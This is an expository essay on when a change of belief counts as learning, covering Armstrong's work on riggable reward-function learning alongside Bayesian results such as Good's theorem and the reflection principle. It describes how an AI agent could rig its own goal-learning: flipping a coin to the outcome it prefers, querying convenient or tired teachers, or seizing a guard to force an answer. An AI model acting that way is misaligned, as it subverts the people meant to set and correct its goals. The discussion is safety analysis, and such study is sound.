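# When a process that looks like learning really is learning, with preferences as the test case

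## What learning a preference means and why the question arises

Learning, in the everyday sense, is change that comes from experience. Preference learning is learning what somebody wants. A shopkeeper does it when she works out a regular customer's taste. Engineers try to build AI systems that do it by inferring their goals from human behaviour or human answers, so that no programmer has to write the goals down. Such a process usually starts with an opinion, takes in evidence and ends with a revised opinion. But a process can have all of those parts and still let the supposed learner decide what the answer will be, and then it is doubtful whether anybody learned anything.

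### A coin on a rock

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives an example in *Learning and manipulating learning*. Somebody flips a coin and leaves it on a rock. In an hour, an agent (a person or machine that chooses actions) will have access to the coin for a few minutes. The agent currently assigns probability 1/2 to the coin showing heads two hours from now. It will change this probability to 1 if it last sees heads and 0 if it last sees tails.

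The 1/2 is a *prior*, a probability held before some experience, and the 1 or 0 is a *posterior*, the probability held afterwards. The agent moves from one to the other by *conditionalization*, which means that on learning E, it replaces its probability for each claim with its earlier probability for that claim given E. In this ordinary case of learning, the agent was already certain of heads given that it last saw heads, so it becomes certain of heads when it sees heads.

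Armstrong then adds that access to the coin includes picking it up and turning it over. This changes none of the stated probabilities. An agent that sets the coin to heads will last observe heads and will correctly conclude that the coin shows heads. This looks like pure manipulation of the outcome, but formally it is still a prior with an update.

What gives it away is an average. *Conservation of expected evidence* is the rule that the present probability of a claim equals the average of the probabilities one expects to have later, each weighted by its chance of coming about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gets it in two steps. The probability of a hypothesis H splits into the part where some evidence E turns up and the part where it does not, and each part is then a product:

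$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

An agent that only looks at the coin expects a posterior of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, which matches its prior. An agent that neither looks at the coin nor touches it keeps its prior of 1/2. But an agent that always sets the coin to heads expects a posterior of 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, compared with a prior of 1/2. An agent that cheats less, turning tails over one time in ten, still expects 0.55.

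Yudkowsky illustrates this with the witch trials. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard condemned witches' confessions, described how accusers reasoned. They took both an evil life and a good one as proof of guilt, because witches supposedly pretended to be good. They also treated both fear and calm in prison as proof. If every possible observation raised a probability, its average afterwards would be higher than its starting value, which the equation rules out. A person can still predict which way a belief will probably move. Abram Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the example of someone who mostly believes a universal law. Their confidence will probably rise slightly, because a counterexample probably won't turn up, but a small chance of a very large fall balances this.

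The obvious reply to the arithmetic about the coin is that an agent that knows it will set heads should have given heads probability 1 from the start, so that its prior and its expected posterior agree. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*, a close relative of the conservation rule, requires this kind of agreement between present and foreseen probabilities. Armstrong grants part of the point, saying that "I will last observe heads" has no well-defined probability for an agent that has yet to decide. Philosophers dispute whether someone still deliberating can hold probabilities about their own acts. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a man called Bob who enjoys doing the opposite of what he or others predict, and finds no fallacy in his letting those predictions influence his decision.

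We can avoid the dispute by calculating the average posterior given each course of action and comparing the results. The average is 1/2 if the agent looks, 1 if it sets heads, and 0 if it sets tails. These differ, so the agent's choice affects the expected answer. This comparison doesn't require assigning probabilities to the agent's choices.

### Putting a goal on the coin

Few people have a reason to cheat on a coin toss, but an agent does when the toss decides what it is supposed to pursue. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) provides the formal vocabulary for that case.

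A *history* is the record of actions and observations, $a_1o_1a_2o_2\dots a_no_n$. "Looked, saw heads" and "set heads, saw heads" are different histories of the same coin. A *policy* is the rule that picks the next action given the history so far, such as "turn the coin over if it shows tails". An *environment* is the rule that produces the observations. The coin example has two environments, one where the toss fell heads and one where it fell tails, and the agent's prior gives each probability 1/2. A *reward function* assigns a number to every complete history and formally represents a preference.

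Let heads mean that the agent should follow the reward function $R_H$, and tails that it should follow $R_T$. Armstrong and colleagues use the term *reward-function learning process* for a rule, $P(R \mid h_n)$, that assigns probabilities to reward functions given a complete history. In the coin case, the rule gives $R_H$ probability 1 after any history whose last observation is heads, whether the agent found the coin that way or put it that way.

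Suppose $R_H$ is easy to satisfy and earns the agent 10 points, while the best it can do under $R_T$ is 1. An agent built to maximise whichever function it ends up with expects 5.5 points if it looks at the coin and 10 if it sets the coin to heads, so it sets the coin to heads. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, sees this as a major difference between learning values and learning facts, because the learner already has values when the lesson starts, and they affect how willing it is to be taught. A machine that learns its goals by asking questions could ask the people whose answers suit it, or wait until those people are tired. It can do this without any wrong beliefs, and a good model of its teachers makes this easier.

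### From facts to preferences

Seeing a coin land heads settles that it shows heads, but observed facts alone do not establish what anyone prefers. Somebody has to supply a rule for inferring preferences from observations. Armstrong compares this gap between observations and preferences to David Hume's point that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of what is.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the sharpest version of the argument. It models a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, both hidden. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and accounts for all of the person's rationality, bias and clumsiness. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. The paper proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from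 that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function.

Any behaviour is consistent with any preference. Suppose someone drinks coffee every morning. She may be perfectly rational and want to drink it. She may want the opposite and always choose the option she likes least. She may want nothing at all and drink by reflex. Her friends might say that she would rather drink less but cannot wake up without it. All four explanations predict that she will drink coffee every morning.

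Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest account, as scientists do elsewhere, fails under a reasonable choice of language for measuring simplicity. The three silly accounts are among the shortest descriptions available, and any sensible account has a counterpart of about the same length with the opposite reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible account is longer than the silly ones because it has to state how large each human bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods. An account of those people's real preferences would have to state how large the shift was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

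When two theories of a person's preferences predict the same behaviour, choosing the wrong one can still do harm once somebody acts on it. A helper who believes that the coffee drinker wants coffee brings her more, while one who believes that she drinks it against her better judgement helps her to cut down. In physics, a choice between theories that make the same predictions makes no practical difference. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* invents a theory in which tiny angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts, and one could use it for every calculation without harm.

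More data of the same kind cannot always settle what a person prefers. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two possible worlds produce identical records of a person's life but differ in which action that person would prefer. Any procedure that uses only the record has the same chance of naming a given action in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore sum to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time, however long the record grows. The proof does not rule out telling the worlds apart with a different kind of information.

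How much it helps to have different information depends on what one already assumes about the person. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, economists and computer scientists infer a reward function from behaviour, usually assuming that the person chooses well, apart from some noise. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even then, using the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward can fit the behaviour perfectly but give the wrong reward function, because that number combines what the person gets from the action now with what it leads to later. Watching the same person in two environments that work differently enough can determine the rewards up to a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the person's rationality is unknown, no number of environments is guaranteed to be enough.

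Inferring preferences therefore requires what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These beliefs can't be learned from observation. They think that humans must share some of these assumptions, since people judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree. But a normative assumption can also be bad. For example, someone who assumes that people always act rationally has to conclude that anyone who misses a train wanted to miss it.

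Some recent work tries to choose the assumption linking behaviour to preferences more carefully. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the person is improving in one of two specified ways, not that they already act near-optimally. It proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that no guarantee is possible for others. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes learning the link between reward and behaviour from cases where the reward is known, though someone then has to vouch for those cases.

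### What people mean by "it learned"

People can agree that something learned but mean different things. One may mean that its behaviour changed with experience, which is roughly how many psychologists have defined learning. This kind of test is called a *behavioural criterion* because it looks only at what the subject does or chooses, before and after. Another person may mean that the subject's updates obey a law, such as conservation of expected evidence. A third may mean that the subject came to track something fixed independently of it, as a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room.

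Lawful updating and tracking become *formal criteria* when written as mathematical conditions. Armstrong and colleagues call the first condition *unriggable* (the agent's choice of policy cannot change the expected outcome) and the second *uninfluenceable* (the outcome derives, through the agent's prior, from facts about the environment alone).

Experience can change a person's behaviour without teaching her what someone else prefers. Suppose a grandmother wants to know whether her visiting grandson prefers cheese or jam in his sandwiches, and starts at even odds. She makes jam because it is less work. The boy is polite and eats whatever he gets, so he clears the plate, and she concludes that he prefers jam and makes it every day from then on. Once she had chosen to make jam, her expected posterior probability that he prefers it was 1, against a prior of 1/2, and her conclusion has nothing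 to do with his taste.

Suppose she now reaches into the fridge without looking. She is equally likely to bring out jam or cheese, and she becomes sure that he prefers whichever she brings out. Her average posterior for jam is 1/2, the same as her prior, so the averages satisfy the law, but she has learned only which sandwich was in front. Conditionalization is stricter and rules out her update, because he would have eaten either sandwich and the clean plate should therefore have left her at 1/2.

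If she puts both sandwiches on the table and he takes the cheese, her belief does track his taste, assuming a boy with a free choice takes what he likes. But if the shop has run out of cheese, she goes on serving jam, and someone who watched only which sandwiches she served would see no change and conclude that she had learned nothing.

### Two warnings about the word

*Learning and manipulating learning* draws two warnings from cases like these. The first is that calling a process learning, and giving it some of the properties expected of learning, does not make it learning. Armstrong compares this to early symbolic AI programmers, who would name a token "happiness", connect it to a few other named tokens, and assume they had defined happiness. The second is that some processes that do not look like learning behave exactly as learning does.

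He illustrates both with a riddle. An AI system built to give humans what they prefer does not know whether they prefer cake or death. It meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. It could ignore them, write "cake" or "death" on the ground, whichever is easier to supply, and take the writing as the truth, as in the coin example. It could investigate until it is certain which guard is honest, then ask that guard and believe the answer. Or it could immediately ask one of them at random and take the reply as the truth.

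The careful investigation is open to manipulation, even though it sounds like a model of good inquiry. Suppose the system is nearly sure that the red guard is honest, expects him to say "cake", and would find death much easier to provide. Its instructions bind it only when it is certain and has asked, so it can stop investigating just short of certainty and never be committed to providing cake. If it is powerful enough, it can instead take control of the red guard before asking and make him say "death".

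Armstrong counts the hasty question to a random guard as proper learning, though it looks careless. Before the guard answers, there are four possibilities, since the guard may be honest or lying and humans may prefer cake or death. If the guard says "cake", two remain: the guard is honest and humans prefer cake, or the guard is lying and humans prefer death. The system has ruled out half the possibilities, and because it asked at once and picked the guard at random, it could not influence the answer. It may well pursue the wrong goal, because it assumes the guard is telling the truth. That is a fault in how it infers the preference from the answer, but the answer was still a fact that the system discovered rather than created.

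Even specialists have not settled how to use the word "learning". Armstrong and colleagues say that one process, in which the agent chooses its own reward function, is "not really a 'learning' process at all". Yet their definition of a reward-function learning process includes it, along with an agent that simply writes down its own goal. Armstrong defends this broad usage as a judgement call, because people ordinarily count "ask your programmer" as a way of learning, even though an agent can rig that process too.

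## When a change of belief can count as learning

Conditionalization needs a claim E that the learner has come to know, and often nobody can state one. Suppose a woman glances at a chair in a dimly lit room and comes to think that it is probably green. Her probability for green has gone up, but she cannot name a fact she is now certain of that explains the rise. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, calls this *black-box learning*, a term he takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Probabilities go in and different probabilities come out, and neither the woman nor anyone studying her may be able to see what happens in between. Without stated evidence to examine, it is hard to tell whether the shift came from new information or from a drug, a lapse of memory or manipulation.

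The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a rule for the tidiest of these cases. In *Jeffrey conditioning*, an experience shifts the probabilities of some claims $E_1,\dots,E_n$, exactly one of which is true, without making any of them certain. The new probability of any other claim B is a weighted average of its old conditional probabilities:

$$P'(B)=\sum_i P(B\mid E_i)\,P'(E_i)$$

Suppose the glance raises the woman's probability that the chair is green from 0.3 to 0.7. She thinks the chair is her aunt's with probability 0.9 if it is green and 0.2 if it is not. Her probability that it is her aunt's then rises from 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If the glance had made her certain that the chair was green, the formula would have given 0.9, the same as ordinary conditionalization. Huttegger (2017) explains in *Radical Probabilism* that Jeffrey thought conditionalization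 was only one of many legitimate forms of learning.

Jeffrey's rule describes how a change in one belief spreads to others, but gives no reason to trust the original change. A hypnotist could also have moved the probability of green to 0.7, and the calculation for the aunt's chair would be the same. Some changes have even less structure, leaving only a list of probabilities before and after.

### Why free information is worth having

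People usually like to find things out before they make a decision, but they don't usually like to be drugged first. Decision theory can use this difference to test whether a change of belief counts as learning. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, goes through the proof and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of it in an unpublished 1920s manuscript.

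A horse race finished this morning, and a woman who hasn't heard the result can buy a ticket for 70 pence that pays 1 pound if the grey horse won. She gives q, the claim that it won, probability 0.5. The ticket is therefore worth 50 pence to her, so she declines it and expects to gain nothing. If she can look up the result for free before deciding, she has a 0.5 chance of learning that the grey horse won, in which case she will buy the ticket and make 30 pence. Otherwise she will decline. The chance to look is therefore worth 15 pence to her.

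The general proof compares two orders of doing the same sums. Let $K_i$ be the possible states of the world, $A_j$ the available acts, $e_k$ the possible results of looking, and $U(A_j,K_i)$ the value of an act in a state. Define

$$g(k,j)=\sum_i P(e_k\mid K_i)\,P(K_i)\,U(A_j,K_i)$$

This is the part of act $A_j$'s expected value that comes from cases where the result is $e_k$. Somebody who decides now has to choose one act for all results, so she gets $\max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$. Somebody who looks first can choose a different act for each result. By Bayes's theorem, her expected value is $\sum_k \max_j g(k,j)$. Let $A^*$ be the act that is best now. For every result, the best act given that result does at least as well as $A^*$, because $A^*$ is one of the acts she could still choose. Adding up over the results gives

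$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the result. In the race, buying contributes +15 pence from the cases where the grey horse won and −35 pence from the cases where it lost, and declining contributes nothing from either. Choosing first therefore gives 0 pence at best, since buying would give −20, while looking first gives 15 pence by allowing a purchase only when the grey horse won.

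Skyrms points out that the proof assumes looking is free and doesn't change anything that matters to the decision. He illustrates a failure of the second assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Abbott keeps asking whether it is dry, and asks once more when the time comes to light it. Costello is sure it is, because he lit it a little while ago to check. His test changed the thing he wanted to know about, as turning over the coin on the rock did.

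The decision maker must also be certain that she will handle the result properly. Skyrms imagines a captor who is about to put a worm in a prisoner's brain. The worm will make the prisoner conditionalize on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, so he should not want the experiment. A compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst act available, should not want it either.

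The last assumption concerns how one values acts. Good's theorem assumes the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which the probability of a state of the world does not depend on the act. Jeffrey's own decision theory instead values an act by what one would expect on learning that one had done it, and the theorem fails in that theory. Skyrms shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A psychologist has predicted whether a man will take only an opaque box or also a transparent one that holds $1,000. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that he would take just that box. A follower of Jeffrey's theory takes just the opaque box, because doing so is a sign that the million is there. Now suppose he may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictions are just as accurate for people who look. If he looks, he will take both boxes whatever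 he sees, which is a sign that the opaque one is empty. He therefore refuses to look, even though looking is free.

### Changes that one trusts in advance

The woman who glances at the chair cannot say beforehand what she will see, but she can think about what her probability for green might become. Paul Graves used this to extend Good's theorem to Jeffrey conditioning. Claims such as "my probability for green will be 0.7" replace the results $e_k$, and she updates as if she were conditionalizing on whichever claim comes true.

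For this to work, she has to trust the glance. Given that it will leave her at 0.7, her present probability for green must be 0.7. This is van Fraassen's reflection principle. If $p_1(q)$ is a person's later probability for q, the principle is

$$P\big(q \mid p_1(q)=r\big)=r$$

Skyrms proves that, given the other assumptions, Good's theorem holds for any change of belief that a person trusts in this way, even one that doesn't involve an observation. For example, someone might just think about a problem and hope for a flash of insight.

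The proof is easiest to follow on a graph of the value of the woman's best option against her probability p for q. With the 70-pence ticket, the line is flat at zero until p reaches 0.7 and then climbs. With more acts to choose from, the graph follows the highest of several straight lines at each p, one line for each act, so it can only bend upwards. For any such curve, the average of its heights at several points is at least its height at the average point (Jensen's inequality). Reflection implies that the average of her later probabilities is her present probability. So, on average, she will later value the decision at least as highly as she does now.

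That alone would not reassure her, since a drugged person may also expect to do well. But reflection also makes her present probabilities, on the supposition that she becomes a particular later self, agree with that self's. Supposing that she will later expect to gain 10 pence from buying the ticket, she already expects that buying it would gain her 10 pence.

### A pill and a photograph

A change of belief can conserve expected evidence and still violate reflection. Suppose a pill moves the woman's belief in q from 0.5 to 0.8 with probability 0.4, and to 0.3 with probability 0.6, whichever horse won. The average of her later probabilities is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, which was her prior, so the pill conserves expected evidence. But it violates reflection, because ending up at 0.8 has nothing to do with the race. If she knows how the pill works, then before taking it, her probability for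 q given that she will end at 0.8 is still 0.5.

She could instead look at a smudged photograph of the finish, which appears to show the grey horse in front 64 percent of the time if it won and 16 percent of the time if it lost. Conditionalizing on the photograph takes her credence that the grey horse won to 0.8 with probability 0.4 and to 0.3 with probability 0.6, as the pill does. The two cases differ in how her later belief correlates with the result of the race.

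| | Belief ends at 0.8 | Belief ends at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, grey horse won | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Photograph, grey horse lost | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Pill, grey horse won | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Pill, grey horse lost | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Whether she sees the photograph or takes the pill, she buys the 70-pence ticket if she ends at 0.8 and declines it if she ends at 0.3. If the photograph moves her to 0.8, the ticket is worth 80 pence, so before seeing the photograph she expects to gain 0.4 × 10 = 4 pence. If the pill moves her to 0.8, she pays 70 pence for a ticket worth 50, so before taking the pill she expects to lose 0.4 × 20 = 8 pence, even though she will think the ticket is a bargain when she buys it.

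Huttegger (2014), in *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge*, reasons in the opposite direction from Skyrms. He starts from a postulate about genuine learning, roughly that it can't foreseeably lead someone to make worse decisions than she could already have made, and derives reflection from it. When there are finitely many possibilities, if a change meets the postulate in every decision problem, the person's probabilities must form a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value.

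Any failure of reflection leads to trouble in some decision, as a conditional bet shows. Suppose a person's current probability for q, given that her final probability will be r, is a different number, n. Offer her a ticket that pays $1 if q is true, at a price between n and r dollars, refunded unless her final probability is r. If r is higher than n, she will buy the ticket once her probability reaches r, though she can see now that this would be a mistake. If r is lower than n, she will then turn down a ticket that she would be right to buy today. In both cases she does better to decide before her probability changes.

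The second half of that argument matters because some bad changes of belief do no harm when the bets are fixed in advance. Suppose an experience leaves someone with credence 0.6 in q when q is 90 percent likely, and 0.4 when q is 10 percent likely. Her later credences are too close to 0.5, but with any fixed set of bets on q she still does at least as well as she would have without the experience. The fault affects her results only when the bets depend on her own later belief.

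In *Reflection*, Huttegger (2017) gives three arguments for the principle, including one based on decisions and another based on accuracy. The accuracy argument is that if learning should bring a person's probabilities closer to the truth on average, she should expect it to reduce their error. One can measure the error by the squared difference between her probability for q and 1 if q is true, or 0 if it is false. At a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.25 whether or not q is true. She expects it to fall to 0.19 after the photograph and to rise to 0.31 after the pill.

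The remaining route is the *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to someone when she accepts them but together guarantee her a loss. *Diachronic Dutch Books* gives the bets for reflection, which apply to the pill as follows. Before the woman takes it, a bookmaker buys a ticket on q from her for 50 pence, and they agree to cancel the sale unless her belief ends at 0.8. She also accepts a side bet that wins her 18 pence if her belief ends at 0.8 and loses her 12 if it doesn't. Both look fair to her. If she ends at 0.8, the bookmaker sells the ticket back to her for 80 pence, which now looks fair too. She has lost 30 pence on the ticket and won 18 on the side bet, so she is 12 pence poorer. If she ends at 0.3, they cancel the sale and she loses the side bet, which also leaves her 12 pence poorer.

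These results no longer require a finite number of possibilities. According to its abstract, *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) extends the arguments from coherence and from the value of information to measure theory, the general mathematical setting for probability.

### What conditionalization could have produced

Someone who knows how the pill works can see that it provides no information. An outsider who knows only the probabilities before and after can still ask whether any evidence, known or unknown, could have produced the change.

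The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell answered this in 1982 for a single prior and a single posterior. They allowed themselves to add new claims to the ones the person has opinions about, so as to turn the shift into ordinary conditionalization on one of the additions. Philosophers call this *superconditioning*. Diaconis and Zabell proved that it is possible exactly when there is some number $B\ge 1$ such that, for every possibility $\omega$,

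$$P'(\omega)\le B\,P(\omega)$$

With finitely many possibilities, this condition only rules out raising a probability from zero. Almost any single change of belief meets it, including a move from 0.5 to 0.8, whether the change came from reading a newspaper or taking a pill.

The condition becomes stricter when it covers every posterior that the person might have reached. Huttegger's 2024 theorem is about a shift from a prior $P$ to one of the posteriors $P_1,\dots,P_n$. One can model it as conditionalization on a *partition*, a set of claims of which exactly one is true, if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors:

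$$P(\omega)=\sum_i B_i\,P_i(\omega),\qquad B_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i B_i=1$$

Huttegger calls this formula the generalized reflection principle. The name can mislead, because the formula concerns only averages. The pill satisfies it for q but violates the conditional form of the reflection principle.

One direction of the proof is conservation of expected evidence, with the probabilities of the claims in the partition as the weights. For the other direction, Huttegger constructs the claims by pairing each possibility $\omega$ with a label $i$ for each posterior $P_i$ and giving the pair $(\omega, i)$ the probability $B_iP_i(\omega)$. Summing these probabilities over the labels gives the prior, and conditionalizing on label $i$ gives $P_i$.

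For a prior of 0.5 and posteriors of 0.8 and 0.3, the weights have to be 0.4 and 0.6. The four pairs then have probabilities 0.32, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.42, the same as for the photograph in the table above. Huttegger's construction in effect describes a hypothetical photograph that would have justified the pill's effects. The theorem guarantees that such a photograph is mathematically possible, but not that anyone took one.

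Someone who starts at 0.5 and is sure to end with a posterior of either 0.6 or 0.8 is sure to become more confident, like the accusers in the witch trials. Every weighted average of 0.6 and 0.8 lies between them, so none equals 0.5. No evidence could put a person who conditionalizes in this position, and Huttegger concludes that such a shift is irrational, at least to a first approximation.

The theorem also eases an old dispute about Jeffrey conditioning. The philosopher David Lewis thought that an ideal reasoner always conditionalizes, and that Jeffrey's advice was for fallible people who may mistake their evidence. Huttegger replies that a person who follows Jeffrey's rule and satisfies the averaging formula has an ideal counterpart who conditionalizes on claims that she cannot express. He mentions Skyrms's similar idea that an engineer may see a machine's probabilities shift without any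 evident input while the machine is conditionalizing at a lower level, in a code the engineer can't read. The averaging formula is a check on whether such hidden conditionalizing is possible.

Huttegger treats the formula as necessary but not sufficient for rational learning, and gives an example of a bad shift that satisfies it. Someone will end up in one of two states of mind, and in each she will be 90 percent sure that she is in the other. Both posteriors are unreliable about which state she is in, yet it is easy to find a prior that is a weighted average of them. In his account, the claims she supposedly conditionalizes on are formal constructions that may not correspond to any real evidence.

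The averaging formula does imply full reflection if it covers the person's claims about her own later beliefs and she will be certain which of the possible posteriors she has. The pill then violates the formula. Before taking it, the woman gives probability 0.2 to the joint claim that the grey horse won and that her belief will end at 0.8. She will give that claim probability 0.8 if her belief ends at 0.8, and 0 if it ends at 0.3. The average is 0.32, not 0.2. Recording only her probabilities for q, as researchers do in statistical tests of people's beliefs, would not reveal this. To detect the violation, a researcher also has to know how often the grey horse won when her belief ended at 0.8.

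### Cases against reflection

Van Fraassen proposed reflection as a requirement on all rational people, but philosophers soon found cases in which people break it for good reasons. In William Talbott's example, someone eating spaghetti for dinner is certain that she will later forget it. *Diachronic Dutch Books* adjusts the case so that she only suspects she will forget. If she does, she will remember only that she has spaghetti on about one evening in ten, so she will give probability 0.1 to having had it that night. Even on the supposition that her later probability will be 0.1, she is right to stay almost certain now, because the spaghetti is in front of her.

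In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) retells David Christensen's example of a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who has swallowed a large dose considers how likely she is to be able to fly in an hour, supposing that by then she will give it probability 0.99. The reflection principle requires her to answer 0.99, but Christensen thinks the sane answer is very low.

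Something goes wrong with the person's mind in those two cases, but nothing need go wrong with it in a case from Frank Arntzenius's *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003). A fair coin decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La by the mountains (heads) or by the sea (tails). If she goes by sea, the guardians will replace her memories on arrival with memories of the mountains. Suppose the coin lands heads, and she knows this as she travels through the mountains. When she arrives, she keeps her true memories, but she knows she would have the same ones if she had come by sea, so her probability for heads drops to 1/2. She could foresee this drop on the road, but it would have been silly to doubt the mountains in front of her because of it.

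Rachael Briggs collected many such examples in 2009 and proposed an explanation. Believing a contradiction is incoherent, but believing that one holds contradictory beliefs is only self-doubt, which may be sensible. Briggs argues that, similarly, a person who fails to conditionalize is incoherent, while one who violates reflection only suspects that she will fail to conditionalize. Briggs defends a qualified version of reflection that holds for people who are certain that they will conditionalize, given some further assumptions.

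The Dutch book against reflection is a problem for this diagnosis, because it seems to show that the self-doubter is incoherent too. Briggs answers that the self-doubter's bets do not lose in every possibility compatible with her evidence. If her belief doesn't end at 0.8, the bookmaker never offers the last bet, and the bets she did accept would not guarantee a loss in a world where it had ended there. *Diachronic Dutch Books* points out that this answer works only if she cannot tell what she later believes. If the spaghetti eater will find out her own later probability, perhaps because somebody offers her a bet, the bets she accepts do lose in every possibility she still considers open, so by Briggs's test she is incoherent merely because she knows what she believes.

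Briggs is willing to accept that result because a coherent person, on Briggs's view, must know for certain that she will conditionalize. The article replies with the example of a spectator at a chess game. A chess master tells her that one player can force checkmate in two moves, and she quickly and correctly works out which player it is. She is confident of her reasoning but not certain, and it would be harsh to call her incoherent for that. The article concludes that the Dutch book arguments for conditionalization and for reflection either both succeed or both fail. If they fail, reflection loses one of its three supports, but the other two, the arguments from accuracy and from better decisions, do not use a bookmaker.

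The reflection principle holds up better against these cases as a mark of learning than as a requirement on everyone. Huttegger replies that the counterexamples all involve something other than learning, and he restricts the principle to changes in which a person gains information. Forgetting a dinner and hallucinating that one can fly are not ways of finding anything out. The traveller to Shangri-La fits this reply less well, since she keeps all her memories, but on arrival she loses the ability to tell a true memory of the mountains from a planted one.

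### Who decides which changes are learning

Restricting reflection to learning may be circular. If we recognise learning by checking whether reflection holds, we cannot use the principle to tell good changes of belief from bad ones. Spohn notices a similar circle in Haim Gaifman's generalization of the principle. Gaifman calls someone an expert for you if your probability for a claim, given that the expert's is r, is also r. The advice to trust experts is then a tautology, because an expert is by definition someone you trust in this way. Van Fraassen's principle becomes the advice to treat your later self as an expert.

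Spohn accepts that somebody has to decide which changes of belief are improvements, and he leaves that to the person whose beliefs would change. He keeps van Fraassen's principle for changes she considers improvements, but says that if she considers a change harmful, she should keep her present opinion whatever she may come to think later. For example, if she believes her dentist's appointment is on Tuesday and expects to be confused tomorrow, she should go on believing it is on Tuesday, even supposing that tomorrow she will say it is on Wednesday. After a harmful change, she should defer to what she used to believe if she can find out what that was, which is a reason to keep diaries and archives.

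Spohn argues that no change of belief is neutral, because a change that a person didn't care about would look arbitrary to her, giving her a reason to reject it. A change can be mixed, as when a man learns that he has a meeting with the president on Friday and at the same moment forgets that he has promised that hour to the vice president. Spohn treats this as two changes, one good and one bad, and admits that he has no general rule for combining them. He also doesn't try to settle whether a gut feeling or an epiphany is an improvement, but he says that people who have had epiphanies feel they are in a better position than before.

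Huttegger's derivations avoid part of the circularity. They start from what learning is supposed to do for a person, such as helping her decide better or bringing her closer to the truth, and derive reflection from that, rather than calling some changes learning and then requiring people to trust them. This gives the word "learning" some content that does not depend on reflection. But the woman still uses her own prior to judge whether to expect better decisions. Suppose she wrongly believes that the pill is a truth drug that works like the photograph. Her probability for q, given that she will end at 0.8, is then 0.8. She expects to gain 4 pence from taking the pill and expects her error to shrink, and the bookmaker can't trap her with the bets above, but on average she will lose 8 pence. So these tests can show that a change would be learning according to the person's own beliefs, but they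 cannot correct her if she trusts the wrong source.

A person can also seem to learn from true evidence even though his average posterior differs from his prior. Suppose someone is about to come through the door, and a man thinks there is a 1/2 probability that it is an old friend. If it is the friend, the man will recognise him and become certain. If it is a stranger, the man won't be able to tell, and will stay at 1/2. His average posterior is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, which is higher than his prior. He conditionalizes on something true in both cases, but the two pieces of evidence overlap and so do not form a partition, because his evidence when a stranger arrives leaves open that it is the friend.

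Huttegger doubts that such situations are genuine learning. He cites Bernhard Salow, who showed that these situations let people bias their investigations so that they receive only the news they want. Conditionalizing on overlapping evidence also exposes people to Dutch books and can lower their expected accuracy. Huttegger says these reasons are not decisive, and someone who thinks evidence really can be like this might give up the averaging rule instead. On that view, the man has learned that his friend is here, and his inability to learn the opposite is just a fact about his eyesight.

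The woman who trusts the pill can discover her mistake by checking the result of the race, which the pill did not affect. Someone learning what another person wants may have no such independent result to check. Unriggability, the preference version of the averaging condition, does not by itself provide one.

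## When a preference is learned and when it is chosen

Armstrong and colleagues use the running example of a child who asks her parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Unlike a prediction about a race, their answer can't be checked against a result afterwards, and the child may also get to decide which parent gives it. They chose this example because it is small enough to work out by hand whether she learns her goal or chooses it.

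She can ask her mother (M) or her father (F), once. The parent she asks says "banker" (B) or "doctor" (D), and she treats the matter as settled. That makes four possible histories: MB, MD, FB and FD. The reward function $R_B$ rewards her for becoming a banker, and $R_D$ for becoming a doctor. Banking is easier to succeed at, so $R_B$ gives her 10 points in every history and $R_D$ gives her 1. Her learning process is the rule that turns an answer into a goal:

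$$P(R_B\mid MB)=P(R_B\mid FB)=1,\qquad P(R_D\mid MD)=P(R_D\mid FD)=1$$

The rule stays the same in everything that follows, and only her beliefs about her parents change. Whether she is learning depends on those beliefs.

### The two conditions in symbols

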